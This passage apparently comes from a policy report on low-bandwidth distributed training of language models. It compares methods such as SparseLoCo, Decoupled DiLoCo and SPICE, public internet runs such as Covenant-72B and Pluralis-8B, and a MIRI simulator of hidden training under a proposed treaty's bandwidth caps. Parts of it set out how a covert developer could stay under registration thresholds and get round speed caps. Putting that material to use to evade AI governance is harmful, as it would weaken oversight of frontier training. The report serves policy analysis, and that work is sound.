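Researchers had trouble combining rare synchronisation with compression. Sending only the largest entries of each update gives poor results in plain DiLoCo, whether or not the replicas save the rest for later updates.

SparseLoCo, the method behind the Covenant-72B model, solves the problem by dropping the shared momentum. Each replica instead relies on its error-feedback buffer e, and at every synchronisation it does the following:

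e ← β × e + Δ_r

sent = round(largest entries of e)

e ← e − sent

All replicas then apply the average of what they have sent. The first line has the same form as the momentum rule in DiLoCo, with the replica's own change Δ_r in place of the average. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* describes two experiments that tested whether the buffer can serve as momentum. The loss stayed at 2.76 when each replica kept its own momentum, and also when the replicas erased the largest quarter of the entries in their momentum after each round, much as SparseLoCo subtracts what it has sent. So the parts of an update that a replica holds back are useful as momentum, and the developer can compress updates with almost no increase in loss.

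The main comparison used a 512-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, with 8 replicas and 15 inner steps. The totals below count one outgoing copy of each update.

| Method | Size of one update | Synchronisations | Total sent by a replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, rounded to 8 bits | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
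| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of entries | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of entries | 5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

When the replicas sent only 3.12 per cent of the entries in each update, they transmitted almost 900 times less data than in ordinary training, and the model was nearly as good. An average American household connection could upload one of these updates in less than three seconds.

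The two SparseLoCo rows also allow a rough estimate of how much a speed cap would reduce model quality, since a slower line requires a proportionally higher H × c, the product of inner steps and compression. Measured against 16-bit updates, H × c is about 890 when replicas send 3.12 per cent of the entries and about 2,800 when they send 0.78 per cent. Going from 890 to 2,800 raised the loss by 3.3 per cent, which at this model size would take about twice the compute to offset. To run at full speed, the 100-billion-parameter example in the previous section needed an H × c of about 730 on the average American line, 4,000 under a cap of 10 Mbps and 40,000 under a cap of 1 Mbps. On this evidence, today's connections would reduce quality very little for a developer with eight replicas, while a 10 Mbps cap would require an H × c above 2,800, where quality had already begun to fall. How much further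 it would fall for a model 200 times larger is uncertain, since larger models have so far tolerated infrequent synchronisation better.

How far a developer can compress updates depends heavily on error feedback. SparseLoCo, which uses it, rounds each entry to two bits without measurable harm. DeepMind, whose published algorithm has no error feedback, found that rounding updates to four bits raised the loss by 0.09 per cent, to two bits by 32 per cent, and to one bit by 83 per cent.

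### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google ran the largest controlled tests. Its engineers built Decoupled DiLoCo, released in April 2026, to keep a training run going when chips fail, and its low bandwidth use was partly a by-product. The system divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own replica of the model. A separate program, the synchroniser, holds the shared model and runs on ordinary processors.

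Each learner trains continuously and, after every step, reports to the synchroniser how many steps and tokens it has completed. When a fragment of the model is due, the synchroniser collects it from the learners that have reported and averages the versions, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text. It then applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment back. The synchroniser can proceed with a single learner, though it normally allows a short grace period for others to report. A learner that has dropped out for a while copies the current model from another learner when it returns.

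The grace period was essential to the model's quality in a test with two generations of chip running at different speeds. A synchroniser that never waited kept all the chips busy, but the model averaged only 25.7 on image benchmarks. With the grace period, the average was 37.0 and the chips were still fully busy. In a run where everyone always waited, the average was 37.6, but the chips were busy only 84 per cent of the time.

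Google's announcement, Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, puts calculated and measured results side by side. They deserve different degrees of trust.

| Result | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed between eight data centres | 198 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | Simulation |
| Useful work with 1.2 million failure-prone chips | 27% | 88% | Simulation |
| Average benchmark accuracy | 64.4% | 64.1% | Trained models |
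| Speed across four US regions, 12-billion-parameter model | More than 20 times slower | Close to that of a single site | Real run at 2–5 Gbps |

The bandwidth figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters, one-second training steps and a compute utilisation of 95 per cent. The ratio between them, about 236, is partly due to rounding, since ordinary training sends 16 bits per number in this comparison and Decoupled DiLoCo sends four. If both send 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbps and the ratio falls to 60. Slower steps require less bandwidth, and with five-second steps the four-bit version needs 170 Mbps, three times the average American upload speed.

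The figures for failures assume that each chip breaks down once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Google's experiments used thousands of chips and simulated the failures. The comparison is also unfavourable to ordinary training, because the 27 per cent figure assumes that the run stops whenever a chip fails. If the run can continue on the remaining chips, as some existing systems allow, the figure is 58 per cent.

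The accuracy figures match those of a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. A gap of 0.3 points is well within the noise, as individual benchmarks moved by several points in both directions. The same comparison at three model sizes, with eight learners and less text, gives a slightly more mixed picture:

| Parameters | Tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, decoupled | Images, ordinary | Images, decoupled |
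|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes the two methods as matching at every scale. That is a fair description of the text results, but on images the decoupled models scored lower at all three sizes, by up to two points. This gap disappeared in the trillion-token run.

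For the 12-billion-parameter run, Google placed eight learners in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. They trained at about the same speed as learners in a single building, because each exchange finished within one training step. Ordinary training over the same links was unusably slow, but Google's researchers concede that the comparison is somewhat contrived, since anyone planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth. Their results for this run cover speed, and the evidence on quality comes from the smaller models. The run shows that distance alone does not prevent this kind of training, but not that household connections would be fast enough, because it used 2 to 5 Gbps, which is 35 to 88 times the average American upload speed.

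### Exchanging updates with a few peers

In all the methods described so far, every replica returns to the same common model, so one slow connection can delay the others or leave its owner out of the average. GASLoC, which Cagnasso and colleagues proposed in June 2026, removes the common model. After its inner steps, each replica exchanges parameters with just one or two others, chosen at random every round, and moves towards their average. Information spreads through the group over several rounds. An outer optimiser with momentum speeds this up, and the final model is the average of all the replicas.

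Quality is slightly lower than with DiLoCo. When the 551-million-parameter model was trained with two partners per round, its loss matched DiLoCo's at 8 replicas (2.64) and was slightly higher at 16 (2.72 against 2.67).

The benefit lies in how the method handles slow lines. Each replica i can choose its own number of inner steps, H_i, so that

(number of partners) × (time per exchange) + H_i × (time per step)

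is about equal for everybody. In a simulated test, seven nodes had 1 Gbps and the eighth had 100 Mbps. With one partner per round, the slow node did 15 steps while the others did 30, and with two partners it did a single step. The group reached a given loss much sooner than under DiLoCo, which made all eight wait for the slow one. A cap that applied to only some of the nodes would therefore mostly reduce those nodes' own contributions. If it applied to everyone, there would be no fast nodes to protect.

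*SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) combined these exchanges with sparse updates and error feedback. Sparse updates are difficult to use without a common model, because a change that suits the sender's parameters may not suit the receiver's. SPICE replicas therefore send the new values of the selected parameters instead of the changes, so that any partner can use them.

SPICE is the most direct attempt to limit the rise in loss as replicas are added. On a model with 134 million parameters, ordinary training reached a loss of 3.17. SPICE reached 3.19 with 8 replicas and 3.23 with 128, while GASLoC with two partners rose from 3.19 to 3.37. In a larger test, on a model with 7 billion parameters of which about a billion are active for any one token, SPICE with 8 replicas was within 0.3 per cent of ordinary training.

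The result with 128 replicas probably doesn't hold over slow lines, which limits its importance for a hidden network of small sites. SPICE replicas in these tests communicated after every training step, and the number of partners grew with the group, to half of all replicas. With 128 replicas, each one sent 3.125 per cent of its parameters to 64 partners. That is twice the size of the model at every step, as many values as in ordinary training with the replicas in a ring, and each value also needs an address. For the 134-million-parameter model, at two bytes per value, a replica would upload about 940 megabytes per step, which takes more than two minutes on an average American line. SPICE avoids most of the loss of quality by using the bandwidth that low-communication training is meant to save. With 8 replicas the traffic is one-sixteenth as large, but the method is less necessary in a small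 group.

The speed tests were also far from household conditions. Cagnasso and colleagues limited the connections between eight graphics processors inside one machine to between 1 and 10 Gbps. SPICE ran at nearly the same speed throughout that range, and at 1 Gbps its model reached a 6 per cent lower loss than ordinary training did in the same time. When they slowed some of the links to 100 Mbps for five minutes, ordinary training nearly stopped, while SPICE kept about two thirds of its speed, or 86 per cent if replicas stopped waiting for late messages.

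### Adapting an existing model

A developer who starts from an openly published model needs much less computation than one who starts from nothing, and may also need less communication. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has a separate limit for this kind of training. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning and continued training over connections of about 200 Mbps, with the model split into pipeline stages. They work for Pluralis Research, which trained Pluralis-8B.

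The main pipelines pass on only a random 5 per cent or so of the activations. Both ends of each connection compute the same random selection from a shared formula, so the nodes don't have to send the positions of the selected activations. Leaving out the rest makes the gradients noisy. One additional pipeline, called the anchor, occasionally runs the model with nothing left out, at its own slow pace, and its accurate gradients arrive some 20 to 25 steps late. The other pipelines cannot apply such old gradients directly, so they use them to help separate signal from noise, strengthening the parts of their own gradients that agree with the anchor's and damping the rest.

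The compressed pipelines trained up to 9 times as fast as uncompressed ones on the same connections. When the replicas also synchronised less often and compressed those exchanges, training was more than 40 times as fast, and the models performed as well as those trained without compression. The compression can rely on old information about a finished model because such a model changes slowly and mostly in a few directions. A new model does not change this way, and Ramasinghe and colleagues expect no benefit for training from scratch. A bandwidth cap might therefore do less to stop someone from modifying a capable open model than from building one.

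Pluralis has also worked on training with long documents, which are hard to split among nodes because a model has to relate every part of a text to the rest. Nodes normally broadcast intermediate results to one another in every layer. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2025) compressed these broadcasts by over 95 per cent and trained models of up to about a billion parameters on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Training at 300 Mbps progressed as quickly as an uncompressed run at 100 Gbps. The average American internet connection can download at 300 Mbps, but its upload speed is lower.

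### The scale of the tests

Google's run, which trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, is the biggest of these comparisons with ordinary training for which the model size and amount of text are known. It took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thirtieth of the treaty's limit and a three-hundredth of the European threshold. Most experiments used eight replicas. Google used up to 16 and the GASLoC tests up to 32. Only SPICE reached 128, in a simulator and with very small models. Any estimate for a run with hundreds of replicas therefore extrapolates well beyond the measurements.

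Nearly all the experiments ran on data-centre hardware, but this has little bearing on their findings about quality, because the loss depends on what the replicas exchange and after how many steps, not on the type of connection. A DiLoCo run with 30 inner steps in one building should produce the same model as the same run over household lines, provided that every message arrives. The findings on speed are less applicable to household lines, because most of the tests assumed connections of 1 Gbps or more, with equal upload and download speeds. The tests also used identical or nearly identical machines under one owner's control. Google's simulated failures come closest to the conditions of a scattered network, but its learners always returned, and nobody running them had a reason to cheat.

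## Training runs carried out over the public internet

Since 2024, several groups have trained language models over the internet on machines belonging to many owners. These runs are poor experiments because each project chose its own data, hardware and training method, but they do show which connections people used, how much time the processors lost and how good the models were. The table compares four of them. A dash marks a figure missing from the published accounts used here.

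| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Nodes at one time | Up to 14 | – | Up to 20 | About 60 from contributors, 44 from the operator |
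| Processors per node | 8 H100s | – | At least 8 B200s | 1 graphics card |
| Connection | – | – | 500 Mbps down, 110 up | At least 200 Mbps down, median 703 |
| Compute utilisation | 82% | – | 94.5% | 54% (processor activity) |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 57.7 | 49.0 | 69.6 | – |
| Centralised comparison | LLaMA-2-7B: 61.3 | – | K2: 69.3; LLaMA-2-70B: 71.3 | 63% of a data centre's efficiency; slightly higher loss |

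The benchmark scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested their own Covenant-72B and the other models under the same protocol. The averages are unweighted. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B assume six operations per parameter per token.

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

INTELLECT-1, now mainly of historical interest, used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and updates rounded to 8 bits. Prime Intellect approved each contributor in advance. The nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes synchronising, according to figures that Lidin and colleagues cite. If 14 nodes passed their updates round a ring, each had to send and receive about 19 gigabytes in that time, which requires a steady 300 Mbps in both directions, more than five times the average American upload speed. The nodes were also data-centre servers with eight H100s each, so the run tested training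 over long distances but not on household equipment.

The model performed about as well as expected for its modest compute. Epoch AI estimates that the model would score around 98 on Epoch's capability index, close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained in the ordinary way at about the same time with similar compute. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B did somewhat better on the seven benchmarks but used about 40 per cent more compute.

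Consilience did much worse than INTELLECT-1, scoring lower on all seven benchmarks even though Nous Research trained it with nearly five times the compute on its Psyche network. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, it got 24.2 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The training data may partly explain this, since it included computer code and text in many languages, while the benchmarks are in English. The version tested also came from a project that Lidin and colleagues describe as still under way.

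The training method may have contributed too. Consilience used DeMo, which compresses updates heavily but sends them after every step. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* reports a best loss of 2.83 for DeMo at 512 million parameters, against 2.76 for DiLoCo. The paper promotes a rival method, so the result would be more convincing if an independent group confirmed it.

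### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest of the four. Covenant AI organised it through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing computing power. Anyone with the hardware could join without approval. Each round had a limit of 20 nodes and averaged about 17, and at least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. The run lasted 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or roughly three months.

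Because anyone could join, the organisers had to guard against useless or dishonest updates. In each round, a validator program applied a selection of the updates to the model and measured whether its loss fell on small samples of text. It also checked whether an update helped more with the text assigned to the participant or with other text. If it helped more with the other text, the participant received a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single node could dominate the average. A developer that secretly owned all the nodes would not need these safeguards, so its run would be simpler to manage.

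Covenant-72B's average score is almost the same as that of K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the LLM360 project trained in a data centre with about 15 per cent more compute. It is slightly lower than that of LLaMA-2-70B, which took about 1.75 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. On MMLU, Covenant-72B scored 67.1, slightly ahead of both, but only because of a short final phase of training on 14 billion tokens of better text, including examples of instructions and answers. Before that phase it scored 62.5, three points behind the other two.

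These comparisons rule out a large failure, but they can't rule out a smaller loss of quality from training over the internet. Twenty sites that exchanged heavily compressed updates every 30 steps produced a model in the same class as data-centre models of similar size and compute. However, LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B learned from a better-filtered collection of web text published in 2024. The better data could have hidden a penalty of the size that the controlled experiments found. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled.

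However, each node had eight B200 chips, which have about the capacity of 18 H100s based on Nvidia's specifications. That puts a single node slightly above the 16 H100-equivalents at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require registration. Households don't own such machines, and few offices could power and cool one without preparation.

### The traffic of a Covenant-72B node

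Based on the published compression settings, each node uploaded an update of about 2 gigabytes per round. With 20 contributors, it also downloaded the other 19 updates, or about 38 gigabytes. At about 2,040 rounds in 30 days, a node sent roughly 4 terabytes a month and received 77. In rounds with only 17 contributors, it received data at a rate of about 65 terabytes a month. The training text added less than 50 megabytes per round.

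Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds, which is too short for this much data at the stated speeds. This may be because the speed limits applied to each chip rather than each node. Eight chips would then have shared 4 Gbps down and 880 Mbps up, and the exchange would have taken about 94 seconds with 20 contributors or 81 seconds with 17. The same assumption roughly explains why an exchange in an earlier test, with 8 billion parameters and 15 nodes, reportedly took 12 seconds. It should have taken over a minute at the stated speeds and about 8 seconds at eight times those speeds.

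The report on Covenant-72B gives the bandwidth limits per node, and *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* does not settle whether those speeds or the 70-second exchange time is right. The answer matters for judging a bandwidth cap. If an exchange took 70 seconds, the nodes probably had connections of several gigabits per second, and the utilisation of 94.5 per cent is weak evidence about slower connections. If the stated speeds are right, an exchange took over 12 minutes and utilisation was about 62 per cent.

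The size of the updates is more certain, and it allows an estimate of how the same run would have fared on other connections:

| Connection | Upload time | Download time | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American line (310 Mbps down, 57 up) | 5 minutes | 16 minutes | 49% |
| The same line with uploads capped at 10 Mbps | 27 minutes | 16 minutes | 32% |
| Both directions capped at 10 Mbps | 27 minutes | 8.4 hours | 4% |

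The estimates assume 20 minutes of training per round and no training during the exchange. A cap on uploads alone would have slowed the run by about a third compared with an uncapped household line. A cap on downloads would have slowed it far more. The developers could have synchronised less often, but with both directions capped they would have needed about 800 inner steps per round, instead of 30, to get back to even 50 per cent utilisation.

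### Pluralis-8B

Of the four runs in the table, only Pluralis-8B tested consumer hardware. Pluralis Research ran it for 40 days in May and June 2026 on its Agora system. The company alone operated the first and last of the seven pipeline stages, with 24 machines, and placed four more machines in each of the five middle stages, which outsiders could join.

Pluralis capped the number of contributor nodes that could connect at once, so never many more than 60 of the 330 were connected together. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Would-be contributors sent more than three million requests to join, many of them automatic retries, and the system rejected 99.98 per cent, mostly because the run was full. Counted by internet address, 612 clients applied and 208 got in.

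About 55 per cent of the nodes had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, graphics cards sold for gaming. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, which is made for data centres. Many of the machines seem not to have been in homes. The nodes' median memory was 504 gigabytes, many times that of an ordinary desktop, and their median download speed was 703 Mbps. Contributors may well have rented servers with consumer cards in them. The run is therefore good evidence about cheap graphics cards but weaker evidence about consumer connections.

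In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes Node-0, an earlier run by the same company that came closer to household conditions. Over 1,700 consumer-grade graphics processors helped train a 7.5-billion-parameter model, some over connections as slow as 80 Mbps. Exchanges failed so often that some nodes averaged their updates with only a tenth of their partners. Pluralis let training continue and corrected the resulting drift by averaging a small part of the parameters every five steps. For Pluralis-8B, it changed the method and admitted only nodes with download speeds of at least 200 Mbps. The average American connection meets that requirement, but the laboratory tests behind it also assumed upload speeds of 200 Mbps.

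### How well the consumer network worked

Avraham and colleagues measure efficiency as the number of tokens processed per unit of theoretical computing capacity. Pluralis-8B reached 63 per cent of the figure for a similar model trained on H100s in a data centre, so a developer would need about 1.6 times as much theoretical capacity to train at the same speed. The processors were busy 87 per cent of the time in the first stage and 81 per cent in the last, but only 42 to 50 per cent in the middle stages. Pluralis had put more machines in the middle stages than the run needed, so that it would not slow down when some left.

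Outside contributors provided less of the computing power than might be expected from how many there were. The network had the theoretical capacity of about 40 H100s, nearly a third of it in the two stages that Pluralis ran alone. If Pluralis's machines in the middle stages had the same cards, outside contributors supplied around 44 per cent of the total.

The training loss ended at 2.41. A reference run in a data centre had a slightly lower loss over its 27,000 steps, but it used the same compressed model design and partial averaging. The comparison therefore measures the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not of compression. Only a smaller test, with about a billion parameters and 10,000 steps, measured the effect of compression, and there the compressed design matched a reference run in a data centre.

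Losing nodes did little lasting damage. Around step 40,000 a large group of contributors left at once. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. In deliberate failure tests on the smaller model, training slowed noticeably only when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected nodes completed each averaging round, and it recovered after the faulty nodes left. A regulator who disconnected some of the nodes in such a network would probably delay the run without ending it.

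The run depended on Pluralis staying connected. Contributors sent their parameters to the company's own machines, which averaged them and sent back the results. The company also issued the credentials that nodes needed to connect to one another, and it could exclude a node by not renewing them. Avraham and colleagues say that the run was not decentralised. They want a future version to work without central coordination, but this run provides no evidence that it can.

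Delay apparently limited contributors more than bandwidth did. Nodes with the shortest delays processed an average of 98 pieces of text a minute, and those with the longest processed 58. Part of this gap reflects hardware, because nearby nodes more often had the fast L40S GPU. Timeouts were common when the middle stages averaged their parameters, even though contributors had 150 seconds for a transfer that should have taken well under a minute. The timeouts probably came mainly from dropped connections, departing nodes and trouble with the return transfer. Slow uploads were not the main cause, because data seldom stopped arriving for long enough to explain the timeouts.

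Slower lines make such failures more frequent, but in the preparatory tests at 50 and 100 Mbps, nearly all the averaged parameters still arrived. A cap at those levels would have made the averaging less reliable without preventing it.

### Monthly traffic per node

A Pluralis-8B contributor processed about 80 pieces of text a minute. After compression, the activations for one piece took up 0.8 megabytes. For each piece, a node received three messages of that size and sent two. The extra incoming message was the node's original input, which it had not stored and needed again, along with the gradient, on the way back through the pipeline. About every 16 minutes, a node also exchanged 5 per cent of its parameters, about 180 megabytes in each direction.

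These figures come to roughly 6 terabytes sent and 9 received in 30 days. The table compares them with estimates for the other runs and shows how long each node would take to use up a monthly allowance of one terabyte, counting uploads and downloads.

| Run | Sent per month | Received per month | Time to use up 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 17 TB | 17 TB | 21 hours |
| Covenant-72B | 4 TB | 77 TB | 9 hours |
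| Pluralis-8B, contributor | 6 TB | 9 TB | 2 days |

A contributor with a single graphics card sent more data than a Covenant-72B node with eight B200s. The average contributor had perhaps a third of the computing power of one H100, so it moved more than ten times as much data per unit of computing power as the large node. This is because the pipeline carries data at every step, while a node that holds the whole model can go 20 minutes without communicating.

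Speed caps look less effective than volume caps against this kind of traffic. The 6 terabytes sent amount to an average of 19 Mbps, a third of what the average American line can upload. A 10 Mbps upload cap would have roughly halved a contributor's work, while a one-terabyte allowance would have cut it by more than 90 per cent.

The same allowance would have limited a Covenant-72B node to 25 synchronisations a month, or one every 2,600 inner steps, about five times the interval of 500 used in the main DiLoCo experiments. A developer might fit in more synchronisations with stronger compression or a design that needs fewer downloads. However, nobody has published a large run under such a restriction, and every run in the table used many times the allowance.

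### Reinforcement learning

All four runs were pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then often improve the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the processor time goes into writing the attempts, which separate machines can do without exchanging updates with one another.

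Prime Intellect used this division of labour for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described in December 2025 as the largest reinforcement learning run over the internet up to then. More than 800 nodes helped improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as the nodes that did the training. The ratio was high partly because the software discarded any group of attempts that all had the same score, since comparing them could not improve the model.

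The method tolerates delay. In such asynchronous runs, a node can write attempts with a version of the model that is often two to five training steps old, so it need not stop and wait for the latest one. If a node may be at most k steps behind, then at a minimum

time to download the model + time to write the attempts ≤ k × time per training step

The resulting traffic is mostly downloads. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, so a thousand attempts take about six seconds to upload on an average American line and about half a minute under a 10 Mbps cap. The model is 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which takes 28 minutes to download on the average line, at 310 Mbps, and 14 hours under the cap. With k = 5, a training step would then take at least about 6 minutes on the average line and nearly 3 hours under the cap, unless the developer compressed the model or sent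 only the changes.

A cap on downloads would therefore slow reinforcement learning badly, while a cap on uploads would have little effect. A cap on total volume would also slow it, since a node that fetched a new copy of the model every hour would receive 46 terabytes a month. A rule designed around slow household uploads would miss most of the machines in a run like INTELLECT-2.

Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning on a larger scale for its next model, INTELLECT-3, but trained it in a centralised setting. In another project, SYNTHETIC-2, the company used scattered nodes to generate training data, with the model split among them as a pipeline.

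### Distance from the frontier and the legal thresholds

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, has a rival claim to the largest run. It announced in March 2026 that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, working with China Mobile over 1 Gbps connections. The size of a run is hard to judge from the number of parameters without the number of tokens. The company promised to release the weights and benchmark results of a new version, which it had just begun to train. The 1 Gbps connections, which it described as standard consumer bandwidth, are more than 17 times the average American upload speed.

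Covenant-72B is the largest run with a documented amount of training, but it was small compared with the training of leading models. Epoch AI estimated that the biggest internet runs of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute behind xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B is within the range it gave for them. Grok 4 is a 2025 model, and the leading models of late 2026 probably took more compute to train. The gap in speed is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that one of Microsoft's largest sites, in Atlanta, can do 3 × 10^20 useful operations per second, enough to repeat the whole three-month Covenant-72B run in under half an hour.

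Epoch AI gives a much narrower gap, about 300 times, because it credits Covenant AI's network with 9 × 10^17 effective operations per second. That figure is hard to reconcile with the three months the run took, since a network working at that rate would have finished training Covenant-72B in about six days. The model's total compute, spread over three months, implies about 6 × 10^16 operations per second and a gap of nearly 5,000 times.

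The legal thresholds give a similar picture for the rules that exist and a different one for the proposed treaty:

| Threshold | FLOP | Covenant-72B compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | About 1/200 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | About 1/20 |
| Proposed treaty, ban on training | 10^24 | About half |
| Proposed treaty, monitoring | 10^22 | 48 times as large |

No documented internet run has come near the European or Californian threshold, but the treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP is much closer. The same 20 nodes could have passed it by training for a little over six months instead of three, with the same method and connections. The treaty would not have relied on network monitoring to find them, because their owners would have had to register machines of that size.

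A network of single graphics cards would have escaped registration but been much slower. At the pace of Pluralis-8B, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take more than three and a half years. Finishing in 40 days would require over 30 times the hardware, or roughly 3,400 nodes like those in that run.

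## Simulations and forecasts of training under a speed cap

Nobody has done a large training run under a speed cap, so estimates of how much a cap would hinder a developer have to come from models. Rahman built the most detailed one, a simulator that extrapolates losses measured in small experiments to bigger models, more replicas and slower lines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, had published a similar tool for data centres under ideal conditions, and Rahman extended the approach to many sites with poor links.

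Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. MIRI also produced the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, and the simulator grew out of a search for loopholes in it. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the treaty's drafters chose 25 Gbps as the link speed above which separate machines count as one cluster, because almost no home or office has a connection that fast. The draft also covers any machines "networked to perform workloads together", so it already prohibits a hidden distributed run. Rahman wanted to know whether anyone could still carry one out.

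The simulated developer is well funded and wants to train a model like Llama 3.1-405B. Each node has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100 Mbps connection with 100 milliseconds of latency, and the run can last up to 740 days. The government monitors internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and heat emissions, and inspects suspicious sites. Rahman simulates only pretraining, arguing that it needs the most communication and that a developer who can manage it will find the later phases easier.

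### Operations, useful compute and quality

A distributed run wastes some of its operations. Rahman multiplies the number of operations performed by an efficiency factor η, and the result is the compute that a single data centre would need for the same training:

local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The factor η_H accounts for the compute wasted when replicas take H inner steps on their own. It equals 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 inner steps waste roughly 9 per cent of the compute. Based on Covenant-72B, Rahman sets the compression factor, η_comp, at 0.99 for updates compressed 150-fold, a loss of 1 per cent.

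The largest loss comes from averaging replicas that have learned from different text. The factor for this loss, η_rep, ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 in the simulated runs. The last factor, η_act, applies only if several nodes share a replica as a pipeline, and covers the losses from compressing activations and from stages waiting for one another.

A further correction concerns the size of the model. If each node holds a whole replica, its memory limits the number of parameters, and a developer with compute to spare can only use it by training a small model on more and more text. The Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 rule for dividing compute between parameters and text, puts the best ratio at roughly 25 tokens per parameter in Rahman's figures. Beyond that, extra text helps less than extra parameters would. Rahman therefore calculates

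quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

where χ falls further below 1 the more lopsided the training is. The result is the compute that a well-planned run in a data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

At 100 Mbps, for example, the cheapest run that reaches 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute performs about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, because η is 0.37. Its χ is about 0.63, so the model is only as good as one from a well-planned data-centre run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The European threshold is based on operations performed, so this run would pass it little more than a third of the way through. A developer who only wanted to cross the threshold would need roughly $11 million of hardware instead of the $30.7 million that Rahman estimates, while matching the quality of a well-planned 10^25 FLOP model would take more than $30.7 million.

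Rahman thinks χ penalizes moderately lopsided training too heavily. Developers often train a small model for longer than the rule recommends because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards.

### The cost of 10^25 FLOP at each speed

The table gives the lowest hardware cost at which Rahman's simulated developer reaches 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute. The last column is that cost divided by the quality-adjusted compute.

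| Speed of each node's line | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Cost per 10^24 FLOP, quality-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | $12.9 million | 5.7 × 10^24 | $2.3 million |
| 300 Mbps | $18.6 million | 4.5 × 10^24 | $4.1 million |
| 100 Mbps | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | $4.8 million |
| US average | $30.7 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | $4.9 million |
| Chinese average | $34.3 million | 6.0 × 10^24 | $5.7 million |
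| 30 Mbps | $118.6 million | 6.2 × 10^24 | $19 million |
| 10 Mbps | $2.79 billion | 9.5 × 10^24 | $294 million |

The costs cover chips, servers and the equipment that connects them at each site, but not premises, electricity, staff or keeping the operation secret.

A cap near today's average speeds would change very little. The average American line uploads at 57 Mbps and downloads at 310 Mbps. Using it costs the developer no more than using a line with 100 Mbps in both directions, because sending and then receiving the same amount of data takes as long as it would at 96 Mbps each way. Even a cap of 30 Mbps raises the cost only about fourfold, to a sum that a large company or a government could easily afford.

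Training at 10 Mbps costs about 90 times as much as at 100 Mbps. Part of the extra money buys a better model, because the 10 Mbps run trains more parameters on less text, so the cost per unit of quality-adjusted compute rises about 60-fold. Capping only uploads at 10 Mbps would raise the cost less. If downloads stayed at 310 Mbps, the same averaging would give a connection speed of about 19 Mbps, between the last two rows of the table.

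### Why the cost jumps at 10 Mbps

In the cheapest design, every node holds a whole replica at 30 Mbps and above, but at 10 Mbps pairs of nodes share each replica as a pipeline. The 10 Mbps run needs more than 3,000 nodes, compared with a few dozen at 100 Mbps. If the processors are as efficient while training as in the other rows, the nodes in the 10 Mbps run train for only about 1 per cent of the two years and wait for the network the rest of the time.

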